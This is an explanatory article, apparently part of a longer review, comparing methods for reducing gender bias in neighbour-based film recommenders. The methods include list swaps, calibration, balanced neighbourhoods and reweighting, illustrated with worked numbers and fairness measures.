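Tsintzou proves that GULM has the smallest possible total loss for a given number of swaps. The proof works because each further swap for the same person adds at least as much loss as the one before, so always choosing the swap that adds the least loss never rules out a better combination.

The matching proof for MULM holds if the algorithm tracks each person's total loss correctly, but the thesis's update doesn't do this. After every swap, it adds the person's running total to the cost of each of their remaining swaps, which counts the first loss twice from the third swap on. Three swaps costing 0.01 each appear to cost 0.04 instead of 0.03. If another person's first swap costs 0.035, MULM would choose that swap, making the largest loss 0.035 when 0.03 was possible. Keeping a separate running total for each person would fix this.

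Both guarantees concern the recommender's own scores, which already reflect the majority's taste. The romances that enter a woman's list under UserKNN are the ones her neighbours support most, and about 80% of her neighbours on the invented film service are men. The correction changes how many romances she sees, but men's ratings still strongly influence which ones.

The selected-only variants add up similarities, so their scores also differ in scale from person to person. Somebody with unusual tastes has less similar neighbours and lower scores, so swaps on that person's list will often appear to lose little utility. GULM would then tend to concentrate its changes on the people whose tastes the recommender already captures least well. Tsintzou did not test for this.

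### What the swaps cost and what remains

Tsintzou tested both correction algorithms on synthetic data with two equal groups of opposite tastes. The algorithms were equally precise in every case and matched the uncorrected recommender up to a preference ratio of 0.65, above which precision fell. The experiment's design implies that UserKNN lost about 15% of its correct recommendations at ratios of 0.7 and 0.8, and about 9% at 0.9. At a ratio of 1 there is nothing to correct. These data exaggerate the benefit of one-sided lists, because the simulated users have no tastes within a category. Tsintzou does not report how much precision the swaps would lose on the film ratings.

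Tsintzou also applied the corrections in each of five rounds of recommendation and acceptance. Groups with a starting ratio up to 0.65 kept roughly the same ratio. For groups that started higher, the ratio in the data still rose under UserKNN and ItemKNN, though much less than without correction. With the selected-only variant of UserKNN, there was almost no drift.

Some drift remains because the swapped-in items have low scores, so people in the simulation are less likely to accept them. Suppose the members of a group start with 50 choices each, 70% of them favoured items, and accept 90% of the favoured items on their lists and 50% of the others. A corrected list of ten has seven favoured items, of which they accept 6.3 on average, along with 1.5 of the other three, so 81% of the accepted items are favoured. If every round's lists are corrected to match the data so far, the group's ratio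 would rise from 0.7 to about 0.76 after five rounds, compared with about 0.84 if the lists were uncorrected and contained only favoured items. To stop the drift, a service would have to correct the mix of items people accept.

Position on the list causes a similar problem. Above a ratio of about 0.75, the corrected lists had all the favoured items at the top and the replacements at the bottom. A person who reads only the first few items would see little change.

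### Calibrating each person's list

Hana's corrected list under GULM has one action film and three romances, while Ines's list still has three action films and one romance. Together the lists match the group's even history exactly, but neither matches the woman's own history. Steck's re-ranking avoids this because it works on one person at a time. It builds a list by trading off the items' total score against the distance between the list's genre mix and the person's history, with a setting that controls how much each counts. With enough weight on the mix, it would give both women two films of each kind.

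Steck's greedy procedure adds the best available item at each step without revisiting earlier choices. *ExCalibR* (2023) replaces it with an exact optimisation, which gives much better trade-offs between calibration and relevance. Some of the accuracy apparently lost in a correction can therefore be due to the search procedure rather than the target.

Calibrating each person's recommendations does not bring a group's bias disparity to zero, because people who rate many items count for more in the group's rating history than in its recommendation lists. Anyone comparing Steck's method with GULM by bias disparity alone would therefore favour GULM.

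### Balancing the neighbourhood

In *Balanced Neighborhoods for Multi-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, Burke, Sonboli and Ordonez-Gauger (2018) intervene earlier, in the choice of neighbours. They adapted SLIM, a method that learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of computing it from overlaps. SLIM's training normally minimises prediction error, and they added a penalty for giving one group's members more of the weight than the other's. UserKNN and ItemKNN have no training step where such a penalty could be added. Burke and colleagues report fairer outcomes on real datasets with minimal loss in ranking quality.

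A gender quota for neighbours would change UserKNN's recommendations only slightly. If half of a woman's 100 neighbours on the invented service had to be women, her average scores would be 0.060 for action films and 0.040 for romances, the same as on a service with equal numbers of men and women. The ratio between them would fall from 1.94 to 1.5. But with an average of 6 supporters for each action film and 4 for each romance, action films would still fill about 96% of her top-10 list, down from more than 99%.

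If women instead prefer romances as strongly as men prefer action films, the quota gives both genres an average score of 0.05. Her list would then be about half romances, whereas UserKNN without the quota would favour action. But 70% of her history is romances, so the balanced neighbourhood still under-represents them. Giving both groups equal influence is a different goal from matching each user's own mix of genres, and it suits a service that wants to show people films outside their group's usual choices.

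Sources disagree on how much balancing reduces accuracy. *Fair Neighbors*, a project page from the Athens research group DARELab, says that the balanced version of SLIM is slow to compute and that its rigid balancing often reduces accuracy. The group offers two new algorithms, one of which is a faster version of the same method. It also says that little other work addresses demographic bias in methods that learn neighbourhoods.

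### Changing the similarities and scores

The easiest corrections change a formula, but their effect on groups is hard to predict. ItemKNN's division removed a woman's tilt towards action on the invented service, yet the same formula moved women towards romance on the film ratings. Researchers have tested normalisation mainly for its effect on accuracy and popularity, so Tsintzou's comparison of the four formulas comes closest to testing its effect on groups.

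Scaling the scores by category can overcorrect. Suppose the service multiplies a woman's romance scores under UserKNN by 1.94, so that both genres have the same average. With K = 100, an action film has 6.6 supporters on average and a romance 3.4. Scaling increases the random variation in romance scores along with their average, and a romance with 8 supporters now outranks an action film with 15. Romances would fill nearly nine tenths of her top 10, leaving the list lopsided towards romance instead of action. Swapping items on the finished list avoids this because it controls the mix directly.

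Another option is to reweight people. If each of the 200 women counted four times, both groups would have equal influence, and a woman's average scores would be 0.060 and 0.040, the same as with the quota. Tsintzou's MovieLens test with equal numbers of men and women is a rough substitute for a trial of reweighting. Balancing the groups cut the shift in women's UserKNN lists by only about a fifth, which suggests that reweighting alone would leave most of the shift in place.

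### Tracing a skew to particular ratings

A service might also want to know which ratings cause a skew before deciding what to correct. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Recommendation Bias*, Zafeiriou, Tsaparas and Pitoura look for the smallest set of past ratings whose removal would make the skew disappear. They use a recommender that scores items by random walks between people and films, a method closely related to the raw-count method in the worked calculation.

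The data came from a smaller MovieLens release, with 670 men, 273 women, 226 action films and 222 romances. For men, the average score of romances divided by the average score of action films was about 0.70, and an explanation had to identify ratings whose removal would raise this ratio to 1. Removing the action ratings of 44 men was enough, as was removing all men's ratings of 22 films, including *Air Force One*, *The Godfather* and *Independence Day*.

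The 44 men, about 7% of the total, were heavy raters with many action films, which fits the large influence of such people in the raw product. The explanation that used the fewest individual ratings involved entirely different people. It consisted of a few ratings each from 320 men, mostly light raters, because each rating makes up a larger part of a short history. A single skew can therefore have several correct explanations, and none of them shows which ratings are "wrong".

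The explanations for individual users were short lists of ratings to remove. Someone whose romance score was about 0.7 of their action score needed at most 12 ratings removed, usually of less popular action films. A site could show users these lists and ask whether the films still represent their taste. However, Zafeiriou and colleagues measured only average scores, and equal averages do not guarantee an even top 10.

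### People hidden by a group average

GULM's result for Hana and Ines is an example of a general problem. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) used the same measures to compare how evenly recommenders serve groups and individuals. One measure, the Gini index, is 0 when everyone gets equally accurate recommendations and approaches 1 when a few people get all the accurate ones. On MovieLens 1M, the paper split people into 12 groups by gender, age and whether they worked. The most accurate recommender, a language model called GLM-4-9B, served groups more evenly than individuals, with a Gini index of 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals. On music data the figures were 0.16 and 0.46. The paper reports similar results for UserKNN but doesn't give its figures.

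Part of the difference between individuals comes from the test itself. On the film data, 62% of people had no hit in their top 10, which alone puts the individual index at 0.62 or more. Some of them may have had no hit by chance, because they had only a few hidden films to find. The differences between individuals still matter for a service that relies on group averages, because differences within groups were always larger than differences between them. No individual measure could reliably replace the group measures either.

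Rampisela and colleagues' 2026 measure adds the condition that only similar people should expect similar treatment. For every pair of users, it multiplies the similarity of their histories by the difference in the accuracy of their recommendations, then averages over pairs. If two people have a similarity of 0.8 and accuracies of 0.3 and 0.1, the pair contributes 0.16. On MovieLens 20M, UserKNN had the highest unfairness of the seven methods, at 0.055, against 0.050 for ItemKNN. This is weak evidence that item-based recommendation is fairer, because the gap is small and more accurate methods usually score as less fair on this measure.

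Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026), in *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, try to improve recommendations for individual users who have few interactions or receive inaccurate recommendations. They add items that a second model predicts these users would like, retrain the recommender, and keep the additions for users who benefit. On the smaller MovieLens release, accuracy (nDCG) for the top 10 recommendations reached 0.199, against 0.096 for the best competing method.

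Their test accepts a user's additions if either that user or the population as a whole gains, so some people's recommendations could get worse to improve everybody else's. The method also uses a neural network. In UserKNN, adding predicted items to a user's short history would make that user more similar to whoever the predictions resemble. For a woman on the invented service, that is usually the male majority.

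### Corrections without gender data

GULM, MULM and balanced neighbourhoods all require data on who belongs to which group, which the recommender itself does not need. A service without this data can ask for it or guess it from names, as the Yelp study did, but wrong guesses mix the groups and so shift the correction's target.

Normalisation, per-person calibration and Baidya and colleagues' method don't need demographic labels, and neither does Rampisela and colleagues' measure for similar pairs. This makes calibration attractive for films, where a person's own history is a sensible guide. A job site could also calibrate every list without asking anyone's gender, but without that information it could not find out whether women were seeing fewer management posts than men.
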